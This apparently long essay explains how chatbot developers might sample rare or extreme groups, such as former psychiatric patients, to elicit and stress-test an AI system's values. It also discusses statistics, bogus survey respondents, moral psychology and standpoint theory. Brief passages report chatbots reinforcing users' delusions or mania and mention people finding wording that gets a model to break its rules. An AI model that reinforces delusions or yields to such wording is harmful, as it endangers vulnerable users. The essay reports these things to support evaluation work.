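Some rare traits are matters of degree. A researcher may want to know whether people who score higher on a distress questionnaire want warmer answers from a chatbot. If the relation is a straight line, the precision of its slope depends on how widely the scores are spread:

Var(slope) = σ² / Σ(x − x̄)²

Here x is each person's distress score, x̄ is the average score in the sample, and σ² is the variance of people's preferences around the line. People far from the average add most to the sum in the denominator, so they reduce the uncertainty most. If scores follow a bell curve, 1,000 people from the top and bottom 2% estimate the slope about as precisely as 6,000 people chosen at random.

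Oversampling people with extreme scores can save a lot of money when selecting people is cheap and studying them is expensive. De Haas (2018), in *How to Enhance the Power to Detect Brain–Behavior Correlations With Limited Resources*, simulated a study that gave 180 people a behavioural test and then scanned the brains of the 15 lowest and 15 highest scorers. This design detected a moderate correlation about as reliably as scanning 100 people. At German prices, the extra testing would cost €1,200, while testing and scanning 70 more people would cost €22,680. A project that gives thousands of people a short questionnaire and invites a few dozen to a long interview could save money in the same way.

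Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues (2024), in *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies*, found a similar gain in real data. They examined the link between age and grey matter volume in samples drawn from about 29,000 British brain scans. Samples with many young and old participants and few in between gave a standardised effect 60% larger than samples with a bell-shaped spread of ages. Fewer than 100 people were enough for a result that would replicate 80% of the time, compared with about 200 for the bell-shaped samples.

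A standardised effect, such as a correlation, measures the strength of a relation relative to the variation in the sample. Sampling the extremes makes the correlation larger but leaves the slope unbiased. If distress and a preference for warmth have a correlation of 0.3 among all adults, the correlation among people from the top and bottom 2% is about 0.6. Kang and colleagues want large standardised effects because they make a real relation easier to detect. Preacher, Rucker and colleagues (2005), in *Use of the Extreme Groups Approach*, worry that someone will then mistake the inflated correlation for the population's. Both points are sound, so a developer can use such a sample to find out whether a relation exists, and report the slope instead of the correlation.

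Leaving out people in the middle is harder to deal with. Suppose that 60% of the least distressed people and 60% of the most distressed want warm answers, but only 30% of those in between do. A researcher who samples only the two ends will find 60% in both groups and conclude that distress makes no difference. *Extreme Groups Designs* (Preacher, 2015) describes this method as a special case of oversampling that leaves out the centre of the distribution completely. Design weights can't fix the problem, because they scale up people who had a small chance of selection, and people in the middle had none. De Haas concedes this and suggests spreading the sample evenly over the whole range when the relation may be curved. That still includes many more people from the extremes than a random sample would.

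Extreme scores also tend to be partly due to chance. Someone who fills in a distress questionnaire on the worst day of the year may score near the average a month later. If a questionnaire's reliability is 0.8, people who score two standard deviations above the average will score about 1.6 above it the next time, on average. Preacher and colleagues add that many questionnaires are most accurate for people who score near the middle, because most of the items suit them. A project that recruits "the most distressed 2%" on one test will therefore include a fair number of people who are usually less distressed than that.

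### Finding 200 people

If nobody has a list of former psychiatric patients, the direct method is screening, which means asking a large random sample a short question and interviewing those who say yes. If 2% of people are former patients and everyone answers truthfully, the developer has to screen 10,000 people to find 200. If each screening costs $1, finding each former patient costs $50.

A British survey of disabled people, mentioned by Kalton and Anderson, began by sending questionnaires to 250,000 households. Nearly 86% replied, but even a high response rate can leave bias if the people being sought are less able to reply than others. The method of contact also matters. American surveys that dialled random telephone numbers reached too few deaf people and too few people with chronic illnesses that limited their activities.

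Where a full assessment is expensive, researchers can screen everyone with a cheap test, then give the costly one only to those who seem likely to belong to the group. In a survey of neurological disorders in a rural American county, people first answered a questionnaire at the door, and a neurologist then examined those whose answers suggested a disorder. Kalton and Anderson cite advice that this is worthwhile only if the second step costs at least six times as much as the first, and preferably 40 times. The first step must also miss very few members of the group. If the group is 2% of the population and 1% of the people ruled out actually belong to it, the screening has missed about half of the group.

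A developer can also search mainly in places where the group is common. This works well only if the group makes up a large share of the residents there and most of its members live in those places. Suppose a group is 5% of the population, and half of its members live in districts where the group makes up half of the residents. Even the best allocation of the sample between districts reduces the variance of an estimate about the group by only 28%. The gain is smaller when an interview costs much more than a screening question, because the developer then spends most of its money on interviews wherever it finds people. Former psychiatric patients probably don't live close enough together for this to help much.

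A developer can also start from partial lists. For a study of deaf people in Washington in the 1960s, researchers combined names from deaf organisations, schools, social agencies and individual informants, and tried to interview everyone on the combined list. They also took a random sample of 1 in 120 from the whole area, which showed how complete the list was and gave people missing from it a chance to take part. If a developer samples one in ten names from each of two overlapping lists, someone on both has a 19% chance of selection instead of 10%, and needs a weight of about 5.3 instead of 10. The developer must therefore find out which lists each person is on, and misspelt names and old addresses make this harder.

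Snowballing, in which members of a group name others, is cheap and can reach people who appear on no list. But it favours former patients who know many others and misses those who have told nobody they were patients. Smith (2019), in *Booster samples of marginal groups vs separate focussed studies*, points out that unbiased estimates from such samples depend on assumptions about the network that may well be false. Respondent-driven sampling, a more formal variant in which participants recruit others, has the same weakness. Smith thinks it is better to study very specialised groups separately than to add them to a general survey, partly because users of the data would then see that the two samples support different conclusions. A separate study can also ask about things that matter only to the group, though a funder can cancel it more easily.

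### People who say they belong

For rare groups, a small rate of error in screening does a lot of damage. Suppose that the developer's question identifies 95% of former patients correctly, and that only 1% of other people wrongly say yes. Out of 10,000 people:

- 190 of the 200 former patients say yes
- 98 of the 9,800 others say yes

About a third of the 288 recruits (34%) were never patients. If they hold the same views as other people who were never patients, the developer will estimate that 63% of former patients want privacy, when the true figure is 80%. For a group that makes up 30% of the population, the same error rates would mean that fewer than 3% of recruits were outsiders.

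An error rate of 1% is also optimistic for many online panels. In opt-in panels people sign themselves up and earn a small reward for each survey, so some claim whatever seems likely to qualify them. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, analysed a survey of 11,114 such Americans that Pew Research Center ran in November 2024. It contained four trap questions to which practically everyone should answer no:

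| Claim | Share who said yes |
|---|---|
| Visited the International Space Station | 10% |
| Received money in 2023 from a railway agency that closed in 1920 | 9% |
| Served on a Polar-class icebreaker | 8% |
| Used Fizzypress, an invented social media platform | 6% |

In all, 18% said yes to at least one. If 8% of people who had never been psychiatric patients said they had, four in five of the developer's recruits would never have been patients.

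Bogus respondents in opt-in polls often claim to be young or Hispanic, two groups that researchers often look for. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* describes an earlier Pew experiment in which 24% of respondents who identified as Hispanic said they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine, compared with 2% of others. Another organisation's opt-in poll made headlines in December 2023 by finding that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to a panel recruited by post from randomly chosen addresses, 3% of that age group agreed. A developer that used an opt-in panel to find young people with extreme views might mostly recruit people who say yes to everything.

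Mercer compared three ways to remove bogus respondents. One measure of success was the share of people who said yes to at least 10 of 15 unrelated questions, which hardly anyone could do truthfully. Removing everyone who failed a trap question cut this share from 7% to 1%. A commercial prescreening service cut it to 2% but rejected nearly half of the sample. The third method, which asked for names and addresses and kept only people who appeared in a national voter file, raised it to 12%. Half of the sample had refused to give their details, and those who refused were mostly genuine, while some bogus respondents gave details that matched a real voter.

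A developer that recruits former psychiatric patients and asks for hospital letters may lose the people with the best reasons for privacy and keep some who can forge a convincing letter. Trap questions avoid that risk, but they can't catch someone who lies about one thing and answers everything else carefully, or someone who honestly misunderstands what counts as a psychiatric ward. Random sampling by address removes most of the incentive to lie, since people can't sign themselves up, but it brings back the cost of screening 10,000 people.

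### When a group has no list or clear boundary

So far the example has treated 2% as known. The design weights depend on it, because each weight is a group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. A census gives the population share for Alaskans, but the share for disabled people depends on how disability is defined. Asking who uses a wheelchair, who has any long-term condition that limits daily life, or who receives a disability benefit will pick out different people, and many who meet one definition wouldn't call themselves disabled.

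If 80% of the group and 30% of everyone else say yes, the overall figure is 31% when the group is 2% of the population, 35% when it is 10%, and 40% when it is 20%. In practice, a broader definition would also change the 80%, since it would bring in people with milder or different conditions. The developer can report results for several plausible definitions but can't use statistics to choose between them.

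Official lists are incomplete, since a benefits register leaves out disabled people who never applied and hospital records leave out people who avoid hospitals. Those who avoid hospitals may well differ from recorded patients in what they want from a chatbot. Ordinary household surveys leave out people who live in institutions. The population figures that Mercer used for weighting also cover only adults outside institutions, so someone on a long-stay psychiatric ward is missing from both the sample and the benchmark. Kalton and Anderson note that surveys can include such people by asking households about their relatives. But the relatives have to know about the condition and be willing to disclose it, and they may have no right to do so.

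People can also join or leave a group while a project is under way. Smith gives recent mothers and people in poverty as examples, and many psychiatric conditions also come and go. People recruited during a crisis are a different population from people who remember one, even if both groups have the same diagnosis.

In these conditions a project can still describe what its 200 participants think and how much they disagree, but it can't honestly report the result as the view of disabled people with a margin of error of 7 points. That matters less if the developer wants to find faults in a set of values rather than make an estimate, since one person can be enough to reveal a fault.

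## Can people at the extremes stress-test a set of values?

Suppose a developer gives its chatbot the rule "If a user seems to be in danger, urge them to tell their family." A thousand randomly chosen people might all approve. Then a woman who has left her husband says that her brothers have threatened to kill her for it, and that she is safe only while they don't know where she is. The developer can see from her case alone that something is wrong with the rule, without knowing how many women are in her position.

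Her objection illustrates an argument for seeking out people at the extremes:

1. One sound counterexample refutes a rule that is meant for everyone.
2. Counterexamples are most common among people in unusual situations.
3. A developer that wants to find the faults in its rules should therefore oversample those people.

The argument assumes that these people will notice the fault and mention it, and that the developer can tell which objections are sound.

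A single counterexample refutes only a rule that allows no exceptions, and much of what developers write for their models is closer to a default. The woman's case shows that the chatbot should find out whether the family is the danger before it advises someone to tell them. It doesn't show that the advice is bad in general, and dropping it altogether would hurt the many users whose families would help them.

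### How much faster do the right people find a fault?

Let p be the chance that a person, when asked, would notice a particular fault, and n the number of people asked. If they notice it independently of each other, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a fault affects only a group that makes up 5% of the population, and 1 in 5 of its members would notice it. Then 1 in 100 people overall would notice it, so a random sample of 100 people would have a 63% chance of finding it. A sample of 20 people from the group would have a 99% chance. A random sample would need about 450 people to do as well.

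This comparison assumes the developer has picked the right group. If the 20 recruits are no more likely than anyone else to notice the fault, they have only an 18% chance of finding it. To match 100 random people, the recruits have to be about five times as likely to notice it as the average person. A developer that isn't sure where the fault lies could recruit five people from each of four groups. If members of only one of those groups can see the fault, the chance of finding it is still 67%.

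Twenty people from the same women's refuge may also have had similar experiences, so the later recruits add less than the formula implies. All twenty could miss something that an old man afraid of his sons would notice immediately.

Usability testers have used this formula since the early 1990s, when Jakob Nielsen and Thomas Landauer estimated that one test user finds about 31% of the faults in an interface. At that rate, five users would find about 84%. But 31% is an average over all faults, including many that any user could encounter. Five sighted users won't find a fault that affects only blind people who use screen readers.

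### Outliers in research and design

Qualitative researchers have long chosen some cases because they are extreme. Michael Quinn Patton's textbooks on evaluation list "extreme or deviant case sampling" among the standard methods. An evaluator of a training course might interview only the people who dropped out in the first week and those who did best. Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish scholar of planning, defended the practice in 2006 with the philosopher Karl Popper's example that a single black swan is enough to refute the claim that all swans are white.

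Researchers have also used this method to study chatbots. Tech Policy Press' *We need to know more about how AI is affecting mental health* describes an analysis of nearly 400,000 messages from 19 people. The data came partly from chat logs that people who had suffered AI-related psychosis gave to the Human Line Project, a Canadian organisation. The researchers found evidence that the person may start a delusion and the chatbot then keeps it going, though 19 people are too few to show how often this happens.

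In 1986, the economist Eric von Hippel proposed that companies designing products should study "lead users", who have a need months or years before most of the market and would benefit greatly from a solution. When he and colleagues compared projects at the manufacturer 3M, the company forecast that ideas from lead-user projects would sell about eight times as much after five years as ideas from ordinary ones. The comparison used forecasts rather than actual sales. Lead users are valuable because their problems will later become common, whereas in a stress test the woman hiding from her brothers matters even if her problem stays rare.

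Other designers start with people who have trouble using ordinary products. The usual example is the OXO vegetable peeler of 1990, which has a thick, soft handle. Sam Farber had it designed after watching his wife, who had arthritis, struggle with a metal peeler, and it also sold well to people with healthy hands.

Jutta Treviranus, who founded the Inclusive Design Research Centre in Toronto, has made the most general case for designing from the outliers inward. She pictures people's needs as points on a chart, most of them crowded in the middle and the rest scattered thinly over a much larger area. A design that fits the middle fails as soon as someone's needs change, while one that reaches the edge usually covers the middle too.

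She also describes testing models meant to guide self-driving vehicles on the case of a friend who moves her wheelchair backwards, pushing with her feet. The models would have driven on and run her over. After training on more data about wheelchair users, they made the same mistake with greater confidence, because most wheelchairs go forwards. Oversampling wheelchair users had made the models more confident about typical users without improving how they handled an atypical one.

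Designing around people at the extremes works best when it takes nothing away from anyone else. A thick handle, for example, is no worse for people with healthy hands. But dropped kerbs helped wheelchair users while removing an edge that blind people had used to tell where the road began, so cities added textured paving.

People at the extremes can want opposite rules for a chatbot. One person may be alive because someone raised the alarm about her messages, while another lost his job and spent a month on a locked ward because someone raised the alarm about his. Recruiting both will show the developer that a rule for or against raising the alarm will harm some people, but not which rule to adopt.

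### Rare problems among 800 million users

When a chatbot has a very large number of users, rare situations come up all the time. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated what share of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of a crisis. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* put the number of weekly users at more than 800 million, and the numbers of people below are calculated from that figure.

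| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Chance that 1,000 random users include at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 50% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 78% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 78% |

Some people appear in more than one row. A survey of 1,000 users, about as many people as OpenAI consulted for its collective alignment project, has only an even chance of including anyone with signs of psychosis or mania that week. If it does include someone, that person might not mention it.

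The estimates are rough. As with screening for former psychiatric patients, a few false alarms matter a great deal when the group is rare, and OpenAI accepts some so that its detection system misses fewer real cases. If the system wrongly flagged only 4 in every 10,000 users, these mistakes would make up more than half of the 0.07%. The system must also miss unwell people whose messages don't reveal it. The estimates date from October 2025, and OpenAI warned that they could change materially as its methods improved. But even if the true share were a tenth of the estimate, 56,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania would be using ChatGPT every week.

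Figures like these are a strong reason to check how a chatbot treats people in a crisis, but a weaker reason to recruit them, because there may be other ways to check.

### Could someone write the cases instead?

People with rare traits may use a chatbot much as everyone else does, so recruiting them won't necessarily produce unusual test cases. Researchers can also write such cases themselves. For example, a researcher who has never been mentally ill can write a message from someone who believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts, and see how the chatbot replies.

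OpenAI's tests partly take this approach, using more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations chosen because they are likely to make a model respond badly. An October 2025 update to GPT-5 raised the share of acceptable responses from 27% to 92%, according to the company's automated scoring. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners wrote ideal responses, rated the model's responses or gave advice. When clinicians judged the same response, they agreed on whether it was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI's account mentions "user research", but gives no details and describes no role for people who have been psychotic.

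Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, did something similar on a larger scale in August 2026. It created 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, many of them meant as difficult edge cases, and had them hold over 50,000 conversations with 77 versions of models from eight developers. Automated judges scored the models on 14 kinds of behaviour that Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for three older ones, including GPT-4o.

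Much of the remaining trouble came from models that treated a user's situation as a practical task. For example, a model might help with creative writing about suicide even when the details suggested that the user was writing about their own suicide. Transluce noticed this during the evaluation, so simulated cases can reveal faults that nobody was looking for.

With written cases, no one in a crisis has to take part, which partly answers the objection that stress-testing treats people as instruments. The same simulated user can also talk to every model, whereas no two real users have the same conversation. If developers already know roughly what can go wrong, written cases may well make most recruitment unnecessary.

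But a writer can only write what occurs to them, and few people would think of a wheelchair that goes backwards unless they had seen one. Transluce made its simulated users more realistic with anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude, so it relied on people in distress without recruiting them. If the experts are wrong about what a good response is, the automated judges will repeat the mistake 50,000 times. Unlike a simulated user, a real one can complain that the model followed the approved advice and made things worse. This is probably the best reason to recruit people even when a large set of written cases already exists.

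### The sadist and the extremist

A man who enjoys frightening people may sincerely complain that a chatbot won't help him write threats to his former wife. The rule against threats blocks something he values, and most people would never have noticed this because they have no wish to threaten anyone. But his complaint doesn't reveal a fault in the rule, because the rule is meant to stop him.

Other people can check how the sadist's objection differs from that of the woman with violent brothers. He has only said that he wants what the rule forbids. She has described a situation in which the rule about telling the family, which was meant to keep users safe, would endanger a user. Someone who has never been threatened can see that this matters.

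An extremist may be harder to answer, because he rejects the purpose of the rule as well. Someone who believes an AI system should carry out any request, even one for weapons instructions, may say that every refusal insults a free adult. But "carry out any request" is also a rule meant for everyone, so it has to pass the same test, and the people the weapon would kill are a sound counterexample to that rule.

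Both men could still be useful to a developer, because they may be good at finding wording that gets a model to break its rules. In those cases the model would be failing to follow its values, and the developer can fix that without accepting anything the men believe.

Sorting objections by whether other people can see their point is risky, because the people sorting them can be wrong. Suppose a former psychiatric patient says that a police visit did her more harm than cutting herself ever had. Reviewers who have experienced neither may put this down to her illness. If people in her position know things that such reviewers can't easily see, the reviewers will throw out some of the best counterexamples.

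The philosopher John Rawls faced a version of this problem in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he proposed testing principles against people's considered judgements and revising whichever seemed less credible. He left out judgements that people make when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. This would exclude the judgements of both the sadist, who stands to gain, and the woman in hiding, who is frightened and also stands to gain.

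### People who judge differently after brain damage

Psychologists have studied several groups whose moral judgements differ from most people's, and the results show how hard it is to tell whether a rule is flawed or the person judging it is mistaken.

In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (2007), Koenigs, Young and colleagues tested six patients with damage on both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that is involved in emotion. The patients had largely normal intelligence and knew the usual moral rules, but they showed little empathy, guilt or embarrassment. The comparison groups were 12 healthy people and 12 people with damage elsewhere in the brain.

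Everyone read 50 short scenarios and said whether they would do what each one proposed. In 21 of them, the action would directly harm someone, such as pushing a person off a bridge to stop a runaway boxcar from hitting five others. For these, the patients' odds of saying yes were 2.8 times those of the healthy group and 3.3 times those of the other brain-damaged group. The difference came from 13 scenarios on which ordinary people disagreed or hesitated. In the other eight, which included abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it, all six patients said no every time.

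Koenigs and colleagues called the patients' answers utilitarian because the answers put the greatest total welfare above a rule against harming people. Kahane and Shackel (2008), in *Do abnormal responses show utilitarian bias?*, objected that many of the scenarios didn't test for utilitarian judgement. They asked five moral philosophers to classify the scenarios, and the philosophers found a clear choice between utilitarian and other options in only 48% of those about direct harm. Koenigs and colleagues then repeated their analysis using this classification. The patients chose the utilitarian option 71% of the time, compared with 51% for healthy people and 49% for the other brain-damaged group. When the choice was between duty and self-interest, the patients said yes to the proposed action only 6% of the time, much like the other groups. The original finding therefore held, though it still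 rests on six patients.

Other results make it hard to see these patients as clear-headed utilitarians. In the Ultimatum Game, one player offers to split a sum of money, and the other can accept the offer or leave both with nothing. Patients with this kind of damage reject unfair offers more often than other people, even though accepting would leave both players better off. Koenigs and colleagues attribute this to poorly controlled anger, which the hypothetical dilemmas don't provoke. *The role of social cognition in decision making* adds that people played the game for real money but didn't have to act on their answers to the dilemmas.

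Damage to the hippocampus, which is important for memory, has the opposite effect. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) found that patients with this damage approved of sacrificing one person for others less often than healthy people did, and showed more emotional arousal during the task. If a developer asked both groups to test the rule "never kill one person to save several", one group would say it is too strict, and the other would say it is right more often than most people think.

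### Psychopathic traits and the same dilemmas

In *The mismeasure of morals*, Bartels and Pizarro (2011) looked for a similar pattern in people without brain damage. They gave 208 undergraduates 14 dilemmas and several personality questionnaires. Students who were more willing to sacrifice one person to save others tended to score higher on psychopathy (a correlation of 0.38), on Machiavellianism, meaning a cynical and manipulative attitude to people (0.35), and on a scale of feeling that life has no meaning (0.21). With only the seven dilemmas that had passed Kahane and Shackel's test, the correlations were 0.30, 0.19 and 0.21.

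Bartels and Pizarro criticized the practice, common among psychologists at the time, of treating the utilitarian answer as correct and other answers as errors. They argued that by this standard, the best moral judges would include many callous people, but they didn't conclude that utilitarianism is false.

A correlation of 0.38 means psychopathy scores account for about 14% of the variation in answers. Paytas (2014), in *Sometimes Psychopaths get it Right*, points out that the "high" scorers were the top third of the students and may not have been especially callous. In nine of the 14 dilemmas, the sacrifice would also save the person answering, so selfishness could produce the same answer as concern for the greatest number. The students also said what they would do, which may differ from what they thought was right.

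*High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* reports a study that asked 102 students whether they would sacrifice one person to save others, and whether doing so was acceptable. Those with stronger psychopathic traits more often said they would make the sacrifice, but were no more likely to call it acceptable. *Rational, emotional, or both?* cites a meta-analysis that found only a small relationship between psychopathic traits and unusual moral judgements overall.

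Studies of criminal offenders and psychiatric patients had often found no reliable link. Bartels and Pizarro suggest that these participants may have tried to seem average, in case their answers affected their treatment or imprisonment. If so, the people a developer recruits from prisons or locked wards because they are unusual may give the most conventional answers.

### Is an unusual judgement evidence of what is right?

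The experiments show that emotion probably affects people's moral judgements, but comparing groups can't settle whether it makes those judgements better or worse, because that is a moral question. Some researchers think that emotion distorts moral judgement, in which case people who feel less of it should judge better. Others think that horror at pushing someone off a bridge is how people recognise a serious wrong, in which case the patients are missing something. The experiments fit both views, so the patients' lack of emotion isn't in itself a reason to trust their answers or to dismiss them.

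Paytas argues that the character of the people who tend to make a judgement is a poor guide to whether it is right. In one of his examples, you are trapped in wreckage with a stranger and can save either your own life or her leg. Nearly every moral theory permits you to save your life. Cold, selfish people would probably all get this right, while a few extremely generous people might wrongly insist on saving the leg. He admits that he has no data on who would say what, but even if a survey showed that callous people were the most likely to save their own life, nobody would have a reason to change their mind.

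An unusual person's objection to a rule is weak evidence that the rule is wrong, whether that person is admirable, pitiable or callous. A reason that other people can examine is much better evidence, whether it comes from an unusual person or an ordinary one. Consulting people at the extremes can improve the chance of hearing such a reason.

People can also give the same verdict for opposite reasons, which the verdict alone doesn't show. In *'Utilitarian' judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern*, Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2015) tested whether people who would sacrifice one person to save several care more about everyone's welfare. In their first study, 194 American crowdworkers answered four dilemmas. Those who endorsed the sacrifice also tended to be more lenient about business misconduct such as padding an expense account (correlation 0.25). Across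 the studies, such people identified less with humanity as a whole and showed no greater impartial concern for others.

Preference labels have the same weakness because they record a choice but not the reason for it. A developer that recruits people to find faults in its values therefore has to ask them why they object. If it collects only votes or ratings, it will learn very little from the people who were hardest to recruit.

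## Do people in vulnerable positions know something others miss?

The previous section left open whether reviewers should believe the former psychiatric patient who says a police visit harmed her more than cutting herself did. Philosophers who think someone in her position may know more than the reviewers often appeal to standpoint theory, the view that people in a marginalised position can come to know things others miss by reflecting critically on that position.

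Karl Marx argued that a ruling class's ideas come to look like plain facts, and that workers were in the best position to see through them. In 1983 the political theorist Nancy Hartsock made a similar argument about women. Milanovich (2025), in *Distinguishing Situated Knowledge and Standpoint Theory*, divides the theory into three claims, roughly as follows:

1. People's place in society affects what they can easily learn and what they tend to overlook.
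2. A standpoint doesn't come automatically with that place. People achieve it through an intellectual or political struggle against the beliefs that dominate their society.
3. On some subjects, people who have achieved a standpoint have an advantage over those who haven't.

Someone can accept that a person's position affects what they know without accepting the rest. Milanovich gives the example of overnight workers, who learn things about a city that day workers have no reason to notice.

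*Why Standpoint Matters* (Wylie, 2003) uses a detective novel by Barbara Neely to explain how a low social position can give someone an advantage in understanding what is going on. Its heroine, Blanche, is a Black domestic worker for a rich white family that is hiding a murder. The family talk in front of her as if she weren't there, and she sees what they throw away when she empties their bins. She can check what she learns with other people who know the town's domestic workers. She has also had to learn to read her employers, who have never needed to read her, and she has nothing to gain from believing their version of events.

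A novel can't prove that real domestic workers have these advantages, but a psychiatric patient could plausibly have them. A woman on a locked ward sees how the nurses behave after the doctor leaves and soon learns which remarks will delay her discharge.

Wylie doubts that any standpoint theorist ever held that being poor, Black or ill automatically makes people wiser, though critics often attribute this view to them. Tilton (2024), in *That's Above My Paygrade*, calls the view implausible, partly because it can't explain why some marginalised people sincerely accept the beliefs that keep them down.

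### Psychiatric patients as critics of psychiatry

*Standpoint Theory and the Psy Sciences* (Friesen and Goldstein, 2023) applies the theory to people who have used mental health services. A diagnosis can bring stigma, forced treatment and a reputation for being irrational, though many patients are grateful for their care and don't feel marginalised. Those who do feel marginalised gain a standpoint only after examining how psychiatrists formed their beliefs about patients. Some do this by reading on their own, and others in support groups or as researchers. Judi Chamberlin, who co-founded the Mental Patient Liberation Front in Boston, wrote in 1978 that many patients believed they had deserved what happened to them. In the groups she described, former patients compared their experiences and began to see them differently.

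Therefore, if a developer recruits 200 former psychiatric patients, not all of them will have a standpoint, because some will have thought hard about psychiatry and others will want to forget it.

Friesen and Goldstein base their argument on cases in which service users changed what researchers believed or studied. One group reviewed research on electroconvulsive therapy, which treats severe depression and some other conditions by passing an electric current through the brain. Unlike earlier reviewers, they included interviews and reports from outside academic journals. They found that fewer recipients felt they had benefited than earlier reviews had reported. Recipients also cared a great deal about memory loss and consent, which those reviews had neglected.

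Service users also challenged the assumption that a patient with fewer symptoms must be doing well. A drug may quiet someone's voices but leave him too sedated to work or see friends. The Hearing Voices Network, which voice-hearers helped build, looks for links between voices and past trauma and helps people get on better with their voices. Marsha Linehan drew on her time as a patient in seclusion when she developed dialectical behaviour therapy, now a leading treatment for people who are often suicidal.

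These are success stories, and nobody has counted the ideas from service users that failed, or compared them with the ideas of researchers who had never been patients. Linehan was a trained psychologist as well as a former patient, so her case can't show which mattered more. The reviewers of electroconvulsive therapy used evidence that anyone could have used, but that their predecessors hadn't. The cases support Friesen and Goldstein's fairly modest claim that people with a standpoint are more likely to notice certain mistakes, not that only they can. That greater likelihood is enough to make them useful to a developer that wants to find faults in its rules.

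### Why such knowledge goes missing

People may know something useful and still fail to get it across. Fricker (2007), in *Testimonial Injustice*, describes one reason. A speaker suffers testimonial injustice when a hearer, out of prejudice, gives her less credibility than she deserves. Fricker's best-known example is from Harper Lee's *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where a white jury refuses to believe a Black man despite strong evidence that he is innocent. In the interview published by Fricker and Law, Fricker describes silencing as the most severe kind, in which the prejudice is so strong that the speaker might as well have said nothing.

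Fricker also describes hermeneutical injustice, in which people can't make sense of an experience, or explain it to others, because prejudice has kept their group from helping to shape the ideas that everyone uses. In the 1970s, Carmita Wood left her job at Cornell University because of a professor's sexual advances. The term "sexual harassment" did not yet exist, so she gave "personal reasons" when she claimed unemployment benefits, and the authorities turned her down.

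*Epistemic injustice in psychiatry* (2017) argues that psychiatric patients are at even greater risk of being unfairly disbelieved than people with physical illnesses, because the stereotypes about them are more common and more powerful. Scholars in Mad studies, many of them former patients, have criticised how philosophers use the idea of epistemic injustice. Disbelief can also be justified, as when a doctor doubts that a patient has taken her lithium because a blood test shows none. Friesen and Goldstein accept that someone in an extreme state may be temporarily unable to contribute to research, but they reject the general view that madness is unreason.

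Oversampling solves neither problem. If reviewers dismiss whatever former patients say about the police, they will still do so when a developer recruits ten times as many former patients. If a rating form offers only "inaccurate", "unsafe" and "rude", a woman who feels that a chatbot spoke to her as a case to be managed will find no option that describes her complaint.

### Who can speak for the group?

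The philosopher Liam Kofi Bright worries that academics will decide in advance what counts as critical reflection, so that a patient would achieve a standpoint by coming to agree with people who have doctorates in the humanities. In 2024 he proposed dropping the requirement of critical reflection and treating a group's standpoint as whatever would win a majority vote among its affected members. Milanovich replies that the majority may have absorbed the beliefs that people are supposed to question in reaching a standpoint. On Bright's view, the standpoint of the patients Chamberlin described would have included the belief that they deserved their treatment.

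The disagreement affects whom a developer should recruit. A random sample of former patients is the best way to estimate how Bright's vote would go and so learn what former patients want. To find hidden faults in a rule, a developer would do better to approach people who have spent years comparing how they are treated with how others are. But if it chooses them for their conclusions, it decides the result in advance. Friesen and Goldstein report that some researchers have done this by inviting service users who already agreed with them.

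Both methods may still miss the people worst affected. In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, Táíwò recalls a journalist who offered him a story because he was Black and she was not. The story was about a kind of poor neighbourhood neither of them had grown up in. If he had, he writes, they probably wouldn't have been on the phone together. People who reach influential positions tend to differ from the rest of their group in the ways that got them there. For example, a former patient on a company's advisory board is likely to be well enough to attend, comfortable in meetings and easy to find.

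Táíwò wants institutions that let people outside those rooms gather evidence and act on it. His example is Flint, Michigan, which changed its water source in April 2014. Within a month, residents were complaining about discoloured tap water with an alarming smell. The state's environmental agency, which had fifty trained scientists, insisted that the water was safe and later produced a report that left out two contaminated samples. Residents then worked with outside scientists, handed out testing kits and showed that the water contained dangerous amounts of lead. They knew something was wrong before the agency admitted it, but they needed laboratory tests to show what it was.

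The philosopher Uma Narayan, whom Wylie quotes, similarly distinguishes daily life under oppression from the causes of that oppression. Oppressed people tend to know their daily lives in detail, but oppression often denies them the education and information they would need to explain its causes. In Wylie's example, workers in a factory on the Mexican border know exactly how managers get more work out of them, but may not know why the company moved the plant there from West Virginia.

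Members of a group also disagree with each other. Friesen and Goldstein reply that standpoint theorists don't expect agreement, and people with different experiences will notice different things. This is a good answer in research, where disagreement can lead to another study, but it helps less when a chatbot must either alert someone or keep a conversation private.

Another critic, Susan Hekman, asked why anyone should prefer the values of the oppressed to other people's. Friesen and Goldstein answer that the oppressed have an advantage in noticing questionable assumptions, not that they have better values. This answers Hekman's objection but limits the theory's use in value elicitation. The former patient may know better than anyone what a police visit is like, but a developer can't work out from that knowledge alone how many such visits would be justified to save one life.

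### How patients and the public value the same illness

For decades, health economists have compared the views of people with and without first-hand experience of a health condition. Health services need to know how bad different conditions are to compare treatments. They measure a treatment's benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), multiplying each year of life by a value for the person's health, where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead.

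Researchers often find that value with a time trade-off. A person imagines living for ten years with a condition and says how many years in full health would be just as good. If she says eight, the condition has a value of 0.8. In a standard gamble, she chooses between living with the condition and taking a treatment that will either cure or kill her. If she would accept up to a 10% risk of death, the value is 0.9. A visual analogue scale is simpler. She marks a point on a line to show how good or bad the condition is.

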